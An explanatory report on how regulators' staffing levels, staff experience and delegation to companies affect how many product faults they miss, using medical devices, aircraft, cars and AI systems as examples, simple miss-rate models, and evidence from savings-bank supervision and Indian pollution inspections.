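# How technical staffing at regulators affects the detection of AI product failures

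## What regulators' technical staff do and how product failures come to light

Regulators of medical devices, aircraft and cars employ technical staff (reviewers, inspectors, engineers and evaluators) to judge whether products are safe. The term does not include lawyers, policy officials or administrators. Technical staff read the files that companies submit, visit factories, run tests and review reports of problems. The share of real faults that a check fails to find is its miss rate. This rate may depend on how many technical staff a regulator has, how long they stay, and how much of their work the regulator hands to the companies it oversees.

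Governments now apply these checks, or looser versions of them, to artificial intelligence (AI), including software that reads medical scans, self-driving cars, and the large models behind chatbots and automated assistants. Almost nobody has measured how staffing affects the share of AI failures that regulators miss. Most of the evidence comes from older products such as drugs, pacemakers and airliners, and how well it applies to AI depends on how closely regulators' work on those products resembles their work on AI.

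### What counts as an AI product failure

An AI product failure is a fault in a released AI system that exposes people to a harm that its maker or the body that checked it had judged absent or tolerable. A fault counts as a failure even if the harm has not happened yet.

Some systems are accurate on average but perform poorly for particular patients. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that a commercial program, which US health systems used to pick patients for extra care, gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. This happened because its developers had trained it to predict health spending as a stand-in for illness, and hospitals spent less on Black patients. Performance can also drift after release even if the software doesn't change. In 2021, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues described how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely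 used alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after the pandemic changed the mix of patients and the system began to give false alarms.

A driverless car, or a software agent that carries out tasks on its own, can take an unsafe action. For example, Waymo's driverless taxis drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing or their stop arms out. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) gives the history of this fault.

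Testers also miss some dangerous capabilities. Before OpenAI released its model GPT-4 in 2023, outside testers found it poor at building working attacks on software flaws. A year later, Richard Fang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a set of tools and the public descriptions of 15 known flaws, and it exploited 87 percent of the flaws. OpenAI had updated the model in the meantime, so the first testers may not have missed all of this ability, but much of the improvement came from tools that anyone could have added.

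### One fault, six chances to catch it

Suppose a company builds a program that flags bleeding on head scans, and the program misses more bleeds on images from one older make of scanner. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such software as a medical device.

The company's own engineers get the first chance to catch a failure. They run the program on scans that specialists have already labelled and count the bleeds it misses. If the test set has no images from the older scanner, the count looks fine even if the program misses bleeds on those images. The regulator's staff are not present for this testing and later see what the company files.

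The next stage is premarket review, in which the regulator examines a product before sale. The most common route for devices is 510(k) clearance, in which the FDA allows a device onto the market because it is substantially equivalent to one already sold, called the "predicate". FDA's *The 510(k) Program*, a training talk for companies, lists what the reviewer must determine, starting with whether the predicate is legally on sale and whether the two devices have the same intended use and the same technology. If the technology differs, the reviewer must also determine whether the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and whether acceptable tests show that the new device is still equivalent. A filing can run to hundreds of pages, and it usually contains no tests on patients.

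One lead reviewer does most of this work. According to FDA's *510(k) Submission Process*, by day 60 the reviewer should either be settling the remaining questions with the company informally or have sent a formal request for more information, which puts the submission on hold for up to 180 days. The goal is to reach a decision within 90 days, not counting time on hold. The work is mostly reading and writing, such as going through a test method and its pass mark, comparing two specifications, or drafting a question. To catch the scanner fault, the reviewer has to notice that the list of test images includes nothing from that make, which requires knowing which scanners hospitals own.

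The FDA clears 510(k) devices without first inspecting the factory. Its investigators visit later and choose sites by risk, so many sites go without a visit in any given year. The share of products, files or sites that receive any check is called coverage. On site, investigators can see records that the company never sent to the FDA. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, gives an example. In 2023, an investigator discovered that a company's warming blanket for hypothermia patients had overheated and burned people's skin. The rules required the company to report this to the FDA, but it had not, and it had no proper procedure for doing so. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the blanket was recalled that December.

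User reports are the fourth chance to catch a failure. An adverse event report is a notice to the FDA of a death, serious injury or malfunction that may involve a device. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must file these reports, and doctors and patients can file them voluntarily. FDA officials told GAO that they receive and review 2 to 4 million a year. Analysts have to notice when a few scattered reports describe the same fault, as happened in 2022 with a silicone breathing tube that could block patients' airways. The FDA wrote to health care providers about the reports, and two days later the manufacturer sent its customers a safety notice. A fault in the scan-reading program would be harder to detect this way. If a radiologist misses the same bleed as the software, the hospital may attribute the error to the radiologist, in which case nobody files a report.

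When reports form a pattern, staff have to investigate. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, describes this work in unusual detail in *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). Screeners read drivers' complaints every day and discard those unrelated to safety, such as complaints about upholstery. Investigators then look for photographs, vehicle histories, insurance records and crash data, and place the hazard on a grid by severity and frequency. In 2019 the agency received 75,267 complaints. It had to review 32,482 of them more closely, but needed only 88 formal investigations. A formal investigation begins with a letter demanding technical documents from the manufacturer and may proceed to an engineering analysis, with tests at the agency's own laboratory. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations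 and Recalls* gives target times of eight months for the first step and 18 months for the engineering analysis.

The last stage is the recall, the correction or removal of a product already sold. For software, the correction is often an update. FDA recall coordinators log the company's notice, propose a risk class, read progress reports and sometimes phone or visit hospitals to check that the warning arrived. A recall can therefore expose a second fault, this time in the correction itself. GAO counted 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Manufacturers had identified the problem in 96 percent of them and FDA staff in 4 percent. The FDA ordered none of these recalls and has not ordered a device recall since 1992. These percentages cover only faults that were found, so they don't show what share of all faults FDA staff detect.

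### Four ways of dividing the work

The scan-reading program passes before a government reviewer. Other products do not, or not in the same way.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify aircraft designs, but it lets company employees do much of the checking under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Hampton (2015), then in charge of aviation audits at the Department of Transportation's inspector general, explained that the FAA cannot oversee every part of so large an industry and that one manufacturer was approving about 90 percent of the design decisions for its own aircraft. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization Designation Authorization*, the company sets up a unit of two or more qualified people, who follow an FAA-approved manual. The company must protect them from interference and conflicting duties. It also pays their salaries,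 although they answer to the FAA while doing its work, according to *Organization Designation Authorization*, a guide by the law firm Adams and Reese.

Delegation changes what the regulator's own staff do. In September 2025 the FAA (2025) let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the agency alternating weeks. The agency said the change would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and check that mechanics were building to the approved design. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether inspectors find more faults by watching assembly than by issuing certificates.

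Cars need no federal approval before sale. According to NHTSA, manufacturers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets every applicable standard, and then they may sell it. The agency later buys some models from dealers and tests them. The standards cover features such as brakes, mirrors and seat belts, and were written with human drivers in mind. Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) notes that there is no standardized way to evaluate the safety of the more automated systems. NHTSA states in the Federal Register that a company may put driverless cars on the road if they meet the existing standards and state law.

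So there was no premarket review to catch the school bus fault. A federal order requires companies to report a crash if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of it, but Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its robotaxis…*. The fault came to light through video from Atlanta, which showed a Waymo car going around a stopped bus. NHTSA opened a probe in October 2025. Waymo finished its software fix on 17 November and filed a recall in December. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified dated from after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, Bot Mutiny reported.

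For large general-purpose models, the closest equivalent to a reviewer is an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after release, using access that the developers give it. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Evaluators spend their time building tests, running models through them and reading what the models did. For example, they test how much a model can help with a cyberattack, or whether someone can get around its safeguards. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer decides whether to release the model, even after a bad result.

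| Regime | Who makes the finding | Approval needed before release? | What the regulator can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device review | An FDA reviewer, from the maker's data | Yes, for most moderate-risk and all high-risk devices | Adverse event reports, inspections, a halt to distribution, a recall |
| FAA delegation (ODA) | Company employees acting for the FAA; FAA staff for findings the agency reserves | Yes | Inspection at any time, investigation of suspected faults, suspension or end of the delegation |
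| Self-certification of cars | The manufacturer | No, if the car meets existing standards | Technical documents, crash reports, a recall |
| Voluntary testing by AI safety institutes | Institute staff report test results; the developer judges whether to release | No | Nothing |

### Staffing and the things that look like it

Headcount is the number of technical staff. Turnover is the rate at which they leave and are replaced, and it changes how much experience the staff have even when headcount stays the same. Delegation means that another organization's employees make findings instead of the regulator's own. Regulators can also miss faults for other reasons, and a study that confuses these causes will attribute the wrong effects to staffing.

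Legal authority is one of them. FDA officials told GAO that when a manufacturer starts a recall itself, they can recommend changes to its plan but cannot require them, and hiring more officials would not change that. Access to information is another. More analysts reading adverse event reports would not have found the burns that the blanket company never reported, but one investigator on site did. A budget pays for laboratories, computing time and travel as well as salaries, and a hiring freeze can leave a funded post empty. Deadlines matter too. If the FDA cut its 90-day goal to 60 days, each reviewer would have less time per file and might miss more, even if the number of staff stayed the same.

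Delegation and headcount are also hard to separate because one can cause the other. The FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) on delegating the certification of pilots and other aviation personnel lists what the agency weighs before it agrees: its workload with the organization, the benefit to itself, and the resources it has to manage the arrangement. An agency short of engineers has a motive to delegate and fewer people to supervise the delegates. If faults then go undetected, either the shortage or the delegation could be the cause.

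### Software that changes after approval

Software may change within weeks of being cleared, whereas a device such as a catheter stays much the same. A company has to file a new 510(k) for a significant change to a cleared device, and the company makes the first judgement of what is significant. If the change doesn't alter the intended use or the basic technology, the company can submit a shorter filing, typically without test data. The FDA can also clear a plan of future changes in advance, which avoids repeated filings but means the reviewer has to assess updates before they are written.

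This work is hard to staff because it arrives when companies release updates, which a regulator cannot easily plan for. Each update also makes old evidence less useful. The Congressional Research Service makes this point about counting the miles self-driving cars travel without a crash, since after an update some of those miles were driven by an earlier version of the software. Turnover probably does more harm as well, because someone who remembers the previous version can go straight to what changed, while a newcomer has to start with the whole product. FDA officials already find device recalls harder to oversee than drug recalls, partly because manufacturers keep improving devices and partly because a fault in something like an insulin pump may be in the hardware or the code.

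Waymo recalled thousands of cars in 2026 after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). By the end of November it had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, in part because they had entered closed freeway lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). An engineer has to work out whether the later incidents came from the old fault, a failed fix or a later update. NHTSA allows itself eight months to investigate a recall, and by then the cars may be running different software.

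## How staff time, experience and delegation enter the chance of missing a fault

A simple model shows how reviewers' hours affect the share of faults they miss. Its numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a real regulator.

### Hours per file

Suppose a reviewer finds the same fraction of the faults remaining in a file every hour. The chance that the reviewer has missed a given fault after t hours is then e^(-t/k), where e is about 2.718 and k is a number of hours that is larger for slower reviewers. If k is 20, the chance is 37 percent after 20 hours and 14 percent after 40.

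Suppose an agency has 40 such reviewers, who each work 1,600 hours a year and share 2,000 files. Each file gets 32 hours, so the miss rate is e^(-32/20), or 20 percent. If 200 of the files contain one serious fault each, the reviewers find 160 and miss 40.

If the agency loses a fifth of its reviewers, each file gets 25.6 hours and the miss rate rises to 28 percent, or 56 faults. Losing eight more reviewers would raise it to 38 percent. The second cut does more harm because reviewers find most faults early, so each further hour removed would have caught more faults than the last. An increase from 2,000 to 2,500 files with no staff cut would raise the miss rate by the same amount as the first cut.

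The smaller agency could instead keep spending 32 hours on each of 1,600 files and pass the other 400 without reading them. If faults are spread evenly, the miss rate is then 36 percent, which is higher than if staff read every file more quickly. But if staff can pick out 400 files that hold only 5 percent of the faults, the miss rate is 24 percent. Selecting files this well would undo about half the increase in the miss rate caused by the cut, but it requires people who know which products tend to fail.

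The curve comes from research on visual search. *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019), a paper on how soldiers find targets in images, traces it to an experiment in which trained observers looked for a small bright spot on a plain background. The observers always found the spot eventually. In cluttered scenes, however, the curve often levels off below 100 percent, so a soldier may never find the target even with unlimited time.

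Reviewers face such a limit when the evidence is not in the file. If a tenth of faults leave no trace there, the full staff of 40 misses 28 percent of faults instead of 20, the same increase as losing a fifth of the reviewers would cause. Adding reviewers could never bring the miss rate below 10 percent, but access to the company's raw data might.

A miss rate of 20 percent is in line with measurements elsewhere. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues) reports that most visual inspection tasks have error rates of 20 to 30 percent, and that inspectors miss real defects much more often than they report false ones. Software inspections miss more, catching 57 percent of defects on average, according to a literature review cited in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999). These inspectors examined manufactured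 parts, code and design documents. A regulator's reviewer has to judge a company's argument as well, so the figures are only a rough guide.

Tests of an AI model follow nearly the same curve, with the number of trials replacing hours and 1/p replacing k. If the model does something dangerous in a share p of trials, the chance that n independent trials all miss it is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(-pn) when p is small. For a behavior that appears once in 100 trials, 300 trials leave a 5 percent chance of missing it. For one that appears once in a million, it takes 3 million trials to reach the same 5 percent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, audited eight sets of tests against a limit of this kind. The sets were large enough to detect common harms but several orders of magnitude too small to detect rare, catastrophic ones.

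Skilled testers can raise p above what random trials achieve by searching for the inputs most likely to cause trouble, a practice called red-teaming. Kaur shows that this search still has a limit, which depends on how well it separates safe models from unsafe ones. An attack that succeeds equally often against both does not show whether a model is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that results depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they run and whether the model has tools. It warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, especially if the testers had limited access or resources.

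### Experience

If eight of the 32 remaining reviewers leave and the agency replaces them with novices who work half as fast (k = 40), a novice given 25.6 hours misses 53 percent of faults. The agency's overall miss rate rises from 28 to 34 percent, or 68 faults out of 200, although its headcount has not changed. The eight novices contribute about as much as three experienced reviewers would.

It is uncertain whether novices take twice as long, though individuals certainly differ. In an experiment described in *What probability distribution describes search?*, 42 people looked for targets in 69 simulated images, and the best searchers were 75 to 85 percent faster than the average one. But this was a difference in ability, and studies of industrial inspectors have found mixed effects of time in the job. Experience probably matters more in reviewing files, because a reviewer has to know what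 should be there. Someone who has handled ten similar products will notice a missing test sooner than someone who has handled none.

Political scientists count staff experience as part of bureaucratic capacity, an agency's ability to carry out its assigned tasks. In *Bureaucratic autonomy and the policymaking capacity of United States agencies, 1998–2021*, Bednar (2023) argues that headcount is a crude measure of this capacity. He used more than 190 million personnel records to score 261 agencies on their policy staff's education, length of service, pay, number and share of the workforce. He gives the example of the Bureau of Land Management, which announced in 2019 that it would move its headquarters from Washington to a small city in Colorado. The headquarters lost 34 percent of its employees with more than 25 years of experience, and staff told reporters that the loss delayed policy work.

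Bednar's scores predict how long agencies take to finish writing rules. They do not measure how well agencies find faults, and he cautions that a workforce able to do one task may be poor at another. He also advises researchers to account for workload, since two equally capable agencies can perform differently if one has more work.

### Wrongful approval and wrongful delay

An agency that loses staff can avoid a higher miss rate by taking longer. If the 32 reviewers keep spending 32 hours on each file, they finish 1,600 files a year and the queue grows by 400 a year. A deadline prevents this backlog, but reviewers then have less time for each file and miss more faults. A study that measures only missed faults, or only delays, could therefore show no harm from a staff cut.

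In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting call approving a bad product a Type I error and rejecting or delaying a good one a Type II error. Both can kill people. Their example of a Type I error is Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck withdrew in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. An FDA epidemiologist attributed 27,000 to 55,000 deaths to its use instead of similar drugs. For Type II errors, they cite an estimate that the late arrival of a beta-blocker, a type of heart drug, caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. They note that this estimate was not based on a rigorous statistical method.

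More evidence reduces the risk of a wrongful approval, but patients have to wait while the regulator collects it. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, therefore models approval as a regulator's decision about when to stop learning, under varying political pressure. In such a model, the regulator may approve good products late but always approves them eventually.

Adding a second reviewer involves a similar trade-off. If two reviewers make errors independently, each missing 20 percent of faults and wrongly objecting to 5 percent of sound products, requiring both approvals lets through only 4 percent of faults but blocks almost 10 percent of sound products. Requiring just one approval blocks fewer sound products but lets more faults through. Review time involves a trade-off too. In visual inspection, as See and colleagues report, too little time leads to missed defects and too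 much leads to false alarms.

### Letting the manufacturer's employees review

An agency short of reviewers can also let company employees do part of the work, as the FAA does with Boeing. Suppose they take 80 percent of the files. They know the product and can see all the test data, so let them catch 90 percent of the faults, more than the agency's own staff do. But they report only a share r of what they catch. The agency's 32 experienced reviewers spend all their hours on the remaining 400 files, which comes to 128 hours each, and miss 0.2 percent of the faults there. The overall miss rate is

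0.8 × (1 − 0.9r) + 0.2 × 0.002.

If the company reviewers report everything, the chance of missing a fault is 8 percent, compared with 28 percent if the agency reviews alone. If they report half, the chance is 44 percent. Delegation misses fewer faults than the reduced direct review only if r, the share they report, is above about 73 percent.

| Arrangement | Agency hours per file | Miss rate | Faults missed out of 200 |
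|---|---|---|---|
| 40 experienced reviewers | 32 | 20% | 40 |
| 32 experienced reviewers | 25.6 | 28% | 56 |
| 24 experienced reviewers and 8 novices | 25.6 | 34% | 68 |
| 32 experienced reviewers, 80% of files delegated, r = 100% | 128 on the 400 files kept | 8% | 16 |
| The same, r = 50% | 128 on the 400 files kept | 44% | 88 |
| 32 experienced reviewers read every file, company reviewers also read 80%, r = 50% | 25.6 | 18% | 36 |

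This threshold is lower when the agency's own review is weaker, so delegates can be less honest and delegation will still look like an improvement. It would be 83 percent with the full staff of 40, and 64 percent with 24 experienced reviewers and eight novices.

The last row of the table shows that company reviewers who report only half of what they find still help if the agency keeps reading every file. The damage in the row above occurs because the agency stops reading the delegated files. The last row assumes that the agency can find what the company reviewers held back, which will not be true if they also kept the evidence out of the file. This arrangement also saves the agency no time, since it still reads every file.

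The company reviewers' ties to the manufacturer could lower r. The manufacturer pays them and may decide on their promotions, and a serious finding can delay a launch that their colleagues have worked on for years. In a field experiment in India, pollution auditors reported more truthfully after researchers changed who chose and paid them. Professional pride, the risk of prosecution and the fear of an audit could raise r.

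Suppose the agency rechecks 5 percent of delegated files and finds 80 percent of the faults that company reviewers hid in those files. A hidden fault then has a 4 percent chance of exposure, so a company that cares only about money will hide it unless the penalty is at least 25 times what it gains by hiding it. If the agency halves its audits, the penalty has to be at least 50 times the gain. Audits need technical staff, so the agency may recheck a smaller share of files as it shrinks.

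*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) sets out the standard theory of this problem. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. In the model, a boss and a subordinate each try to learn which project is best. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss succeeds, she chooses the project herself. Otherwise she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because she might pick something worse. The subordinate therefore controls the decision with probability (1 − E) × e. If E is 60 percent and e is 80 percent, the subordinate controls 32 percent of decisions. If the boss has too many people to supervise and E drops to 30 percent, the subordinate's share rises to 56 percent, although the boss's formal powers are the same.

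Overloading the boss also has an advantage in this model, because subordinates who expect her to overrule them less often work harder to inform themselves. Aghion and Tirole show that a firm does best when its managers are somewhat overloaded. An aviation regulator would benefit only if the company reviewers put their extra effort into finding faults and then reported them. The boss in the model can safely approve a proposal she doesn't understand because her interests partly overlap with her subordinate's, but a regulator cannot count on that overlap when a fault is expensive to fix.

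The model bears on r in two other ways. If the boss rewards a subordinate well enough for outcomes she wants, he will recommend her preferred project. The manufacturer pays a company reviewer, so his pay may instead lead him away from the decision the regulator prefers. A subordinate whose interests differ widely from his boss's may also withhold information that she could use to overrule him. A regulator that can reverse its delegates' findings may therefore learn less from them. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a boss should keep control of decisions that matter greatly to her and those on which she cannot trust the subordinate, and many safety decisions fit both descriptions.

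They also describe an intermediate arrangement in which the subordinate acts without approval and the boss can reverse the decision later at some cost, so she steps in only when the loss is large. Recalls work in much the same way, so a regulator that relies on them will tolerate small faults that would have led a premarket reviewer to send the product back.

Low capacity may weaken delegation further. Huber and McCarty (2004), in *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform*, modelled politicians who delegate tasks to officials. They found that officials in low-capacity bureaucracies have less reason to comply with the law, and that the usual principles of delegation then fail. Their model is about government agencies, so it is only weak evidence about manufacturers. But companies could likewise have less reason to report carefully if a regulator's staff cannot tell a careful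 report from a careless one.

### How companies respond to fewer checks

So far, the number of faults in the model has been fixed, but fewer checks can also lead to more faults. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rational offender compares the gain from an offense with the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. A company can make the same calculation when deciding whether to run a safety test.

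Suppose the test costs $300,000. If the company skips it and a reviewer notices, the company has to run the test anyway and loses another $100,000 to the delay. With the full staff of 40, the reviewer notices 80 percent of the time, so skipping the test costs $320,000 on average and the company runs it. After the agency loses a fifth of its staff, the reviewer notices 72 percent of the time, so skipping costs about $290,000 on average and the company skips the test. Real companies will not all react this way, because lawsuits and lost reputation also discourage them from selling faulty products.

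Carpenter and Ting model a related choice, whether to submit a product. A company knows more than the regulator about its product's quality. It can run trials, whose results everyone sees, and then submit the product, test further or give up. The company is willing to sell some products that the regulator would want to refuse. Carpenter and Ting show that the prospect of review deters companies from submitting the worst products, but review cannot screen out those just below the standard, because the regulator cannot tell them apart from products just above it.

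Their regulator has no staff and only reads the trial results. They note that she would make no errors if she knew what the company knew and could run experiments herself. Technical staff bring a real regulator closer to having that knowledge and ability, so in this theory they should make the most difference for borderline products.

Companies do much of the screening themselves. Carpenter and Ting had reliable records for 16,723 drugs that had reached human trials, and companies had submitted 16.7 percent of them to the FDA. The rest were abandoned or still in development. If companies expected a weaker review, they might submit some of the drugs they now drop, and reviewers would get weaker applications and have less time for each.

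The mix of companies also affects how often a regulator wrongly approves products. In the model, the regulator wrongly approves more products from companies that can run trials cheaply, usually the largest, when development is short, and more from small companies when it is long. The drug approval data supported the less obvious prediction that errors can fall as company size rises. A study comparing an agency's errors before and after a staff cut therefore has to check whether the same kinds of companies were submitting the same kinds of products.

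### Why a rise in recalls is ambiguous

The number of faults found is a poor guide to either the total number of faults or the miss rate when both can change. The agency with 40 reviewers found 160 of 200 faults. Suppose it loses a fifth of its staff, companies respond by testing less, and the number of faults rises to 250. The remaining reviewers find 72 percent of them, or 180. The agency's annual report would show an eighth more faults found, although the miss rate rose from 20 to 28 percent and the number of missed faults from 40 to 70. If companies had not changed their behavior, the reviewers would have found 144 faults, and the products would have appeared to be getting safer.

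Recall counts have the same problem. They can rise because products are worse, somebody is looking harder, or more products are on sale. They also depend on how willing manufacturers are to act, since manufacturers start nearly all medical device recalls.

Software engineers met this difficulty when judging whether an inspection was good enough. El-Emam and Laitenberger describe firms that compare the number of defects found with past averages, taking a high count as a sign of a bad document and a low count as a sign of a bad inspection. This works only if inspections vary more than documents do. Otherwise the firm reinspects good documents and lets bad ones through. Other firms set upper and lower limits on the number of defects found. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, warn that inspectors may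 then be tempted to find just enough defects to pass. Regulators that set targets for findings run the same risk.

### Estimating the faults nobody found

Two reviewers can estimate a miss rate without waiting for accidents by examining the same product separately and then comparing their lists of faults. Biologists count wild animals with the same method, called capture-recapture. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of the next catch already carry a mark.

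Suppose one reviewer finds 30 faults, the other finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60 percent. If she is equally good at finding the faults he missed, her 24 are 60 percent of all the faults, so there are about 40. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap (30 × 24 / 18 = 40). The two lists contain 36 different faults, which leaves about 4 that neither reviewer found. On that estimate, the first reviewer missed 25 percent of the faults and the second missed 40 percent.

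The formula can be biased when the numbers are small. The statistician Chapman devised a correction, which also gives about 40 faults in this example. El-Emam and Laitenberger compared six methods of this kind by simulating two-person code inspections under 48 sets of conditions. Chapman's version was the best guide to whether a document needed another inspection.

This calculation assumes that the reviewers miss faults independently. Suppose the product has 20 more faults that neither could have found, perhaps because both relied on the same incomplete test data. Their lists and the overlap stay the same, so the formula still gives 40 faults, with 4 unseen. But the product actually has 60 faults, with 24 unseen, so the two reviewers together have missed 40 percent of them instead of 10 percent. The formula also underestimates the number of unseen faults, to a lesser degree, when some faults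 are harder to find than others, because both reviewers tend to find the easy ones.

Briand and colleagues tested the method on real inspections by software professionals at a NASA center. The inspectors read requirements documents with known defects. One of these, a 17-page description of a cash machine, contained 29 defects. The estimated defect counts tended to be too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the methods was accurate enough, and some estimates were far below the true number.

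In an experiment that El-Emam and Laitenberger cite, teams of two and four software inspectors did about equally well, and both did better than one inspector alone. If inspectors missed defects independently and each caught half, two would catch 75 percent and four would catch 94 percent. The lack of a clear difference suggests that inspectors often miss the same defects. A regulator's second reviewer may add little for the same reason if both reviewers work only from the company's file. A second reviewer who runs new tests or visits the factory should add more.

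The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on the hardware and the other on the code, their lists will barely overlap even if the two reviewers together have found nearly every fault. With an overlap of 9 instead of 18, the formula gives 80 faults.

Another approach is to plant known faults and count how many the reviewers find. If they find 15 of 20 planted faults, their miss rate on those is 25 percent. Software engineers tried this before they tried comparing two inspectors. According to Briand and colleagues, critics objected that planted faults are much easier to find than natural ones. If so, the miss rate on natural faults would be higher.

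## Experiments and natural experiments with inspectors, auditors and examiners

No AI regulator has let researchers vary its staffing to see which failures it then misses. The closest evidence comes from banking, pollution control and patents. Some researchers assigned checks at random, while others used natural experiments, in which an outside event changed the checks on some companies but not on similar ones.

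### Two field agents for nearly 500 savings banks

In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised America's savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers. The bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas was based in Little Rock until September 1983, when it moved to Dallas at a few months' notice. The agency offered employees little help with relocating, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned.

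Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, treated the move as a natural experiment. Nine of the eleven people who stayed were clerical and administrative staff. The other two were field agents, who split nearly 500 thrifts and 550,000 square miles between them. Later in the decade, a supervisor normally handled at most three thrifts. The examiners who checked the thrifts' books were a separate group and did not resign in such numbers, but examinations also fell and did not recover until 1986. In a later talk, Kandrac and Schlusche (2019) reported that trainees made up 43 percent of the district's examiners in 1984, compared with 22 percent nationally, so the district had lost experience at the same time as headcount and coverage.

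Agencies often add staff because an industry is in trouble, so more supervision can appear to cause more failures. The move to Dallas avoids this problem because its official purpose was to put the office near a large airport. Federally chartered thrifts in every district also followed the same rules. Kandrac and Schlusche could therefore use difference-in-differences, comparing the change in the Dallas district with the change elsewhere.

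Before the move, commercial property, land development and other real estate investments riskier than home loans made up about 7.5 percent of thrifts' assets in the district. Afterwards the share rose by about 5 percentage points more than in other districts, or about 3.5 points after adjusting for differences in local economies and in the thrifts themselves. By the end of 1985 the gap was more than 7 points.

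At the start of 1986, ten other districts agreed to lend Dallas 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. They carried out more than three times as many examinations as the district did in all of 1985, according to Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020), which summarizes a later version of the research. For many thrifts, it was the first full examination in two or three years. Enforcement actions rose 76 percent on the previous year, and the examiners referred 500 cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. The additional risk-taking stopped once they arrived. Dating the trouble by enforcement actions alone would put its start in 1986, but it had been building for two years while few people were examining the thrifts.

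The shortage led to about 24 extra failures, which cost the government's deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion, Bank Director reported. Insolvent thrifts also stayed open longer. Among thrifts that eventually failed, those in the Dallas district had about three times the odds of holding less capital than the law required a year before closure. These capital figures came from the thrifts' own financial reports, so supervisors were slow to act even on reported problems. Measured as a share of the thrift's assets, failures in the district cost about 30 percentage points more than failures elsewhere. In the published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), Kandrac and Schlusche attribute the higher cost to these delays and to the bad assets that the insurance fund took over.

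Oil is unlikely to explain the rise in risky lending, even though Texas and Louisiana had an oil and property boom that ended badly in the 1980s. Thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took on more risk than thrifts in neighboring Missouri, and the Dallas district's thrifts took on more than those in other oil states. Commercial banks of similar size in the same district, which had a different supervisor, showed almost no change.

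The evidence on failures is weaker. Too few thrifts had failed before 1983 to compare failures before and after the move, so Kandrac and Schlusche could compare only across districts. They also studied a single office move, and cannot tell how much of the damage came from having fewer supervisors and how much from losing experienced ones. Thrifts also had an unusual incentive to take risks, because Congress had recently allowed them to make riskier investments and federal insurance protected their depositors if those investments failed. A manufacturer whose customers would sue over a faulty product has more reason to be careful when the inspectors leave.

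Still, this is good evidence for the prediction that companies take more risks when supervision weakens.

### Twice as many inspections

Adding inspections did much less in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 960 factories, run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers chose half the factories at random to receive roughly twice as many inspections. Each extra visit went to a plant picked at random from this group, rather than one chosen by the regulator's staff.

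*Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) reports that the plants averaged about 1.2 inspections in the year before the study, and that around 40 percent received fewer than the rules required. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which plants were in the group with extra visits, so the two groups differed in how often inspectors came but not in how the regulator treated the findings.

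Compliance rose only slightly. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, published in Microeconomic Insights, explains that the plants that cleaned up were mainly those that would otherwise have been just over the legal limit. The extra visits uncovered many more plants polluting at one or two times the limit, but no additional plants at five or ten times the limit.

The regulator already knew where most of the worst polluters were. When its staff chose which plants to visit, half the plants received fewer than one visit a year, while those the staff expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The regulator also reserved its penalties for extreme cases, so another visit to an average plant was unlikely to lead to one.

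Duflo and colleagues then built a mathematical model of how the regulator picks plants and how plants respond, and used the experiment to estimate its main parameters. In the model, inspections that the regulator assigns reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate is less certain than the experimental result because no group of plants received extra visits that staff had chosen, but it fits the finding that random visits turned up few serious violators.

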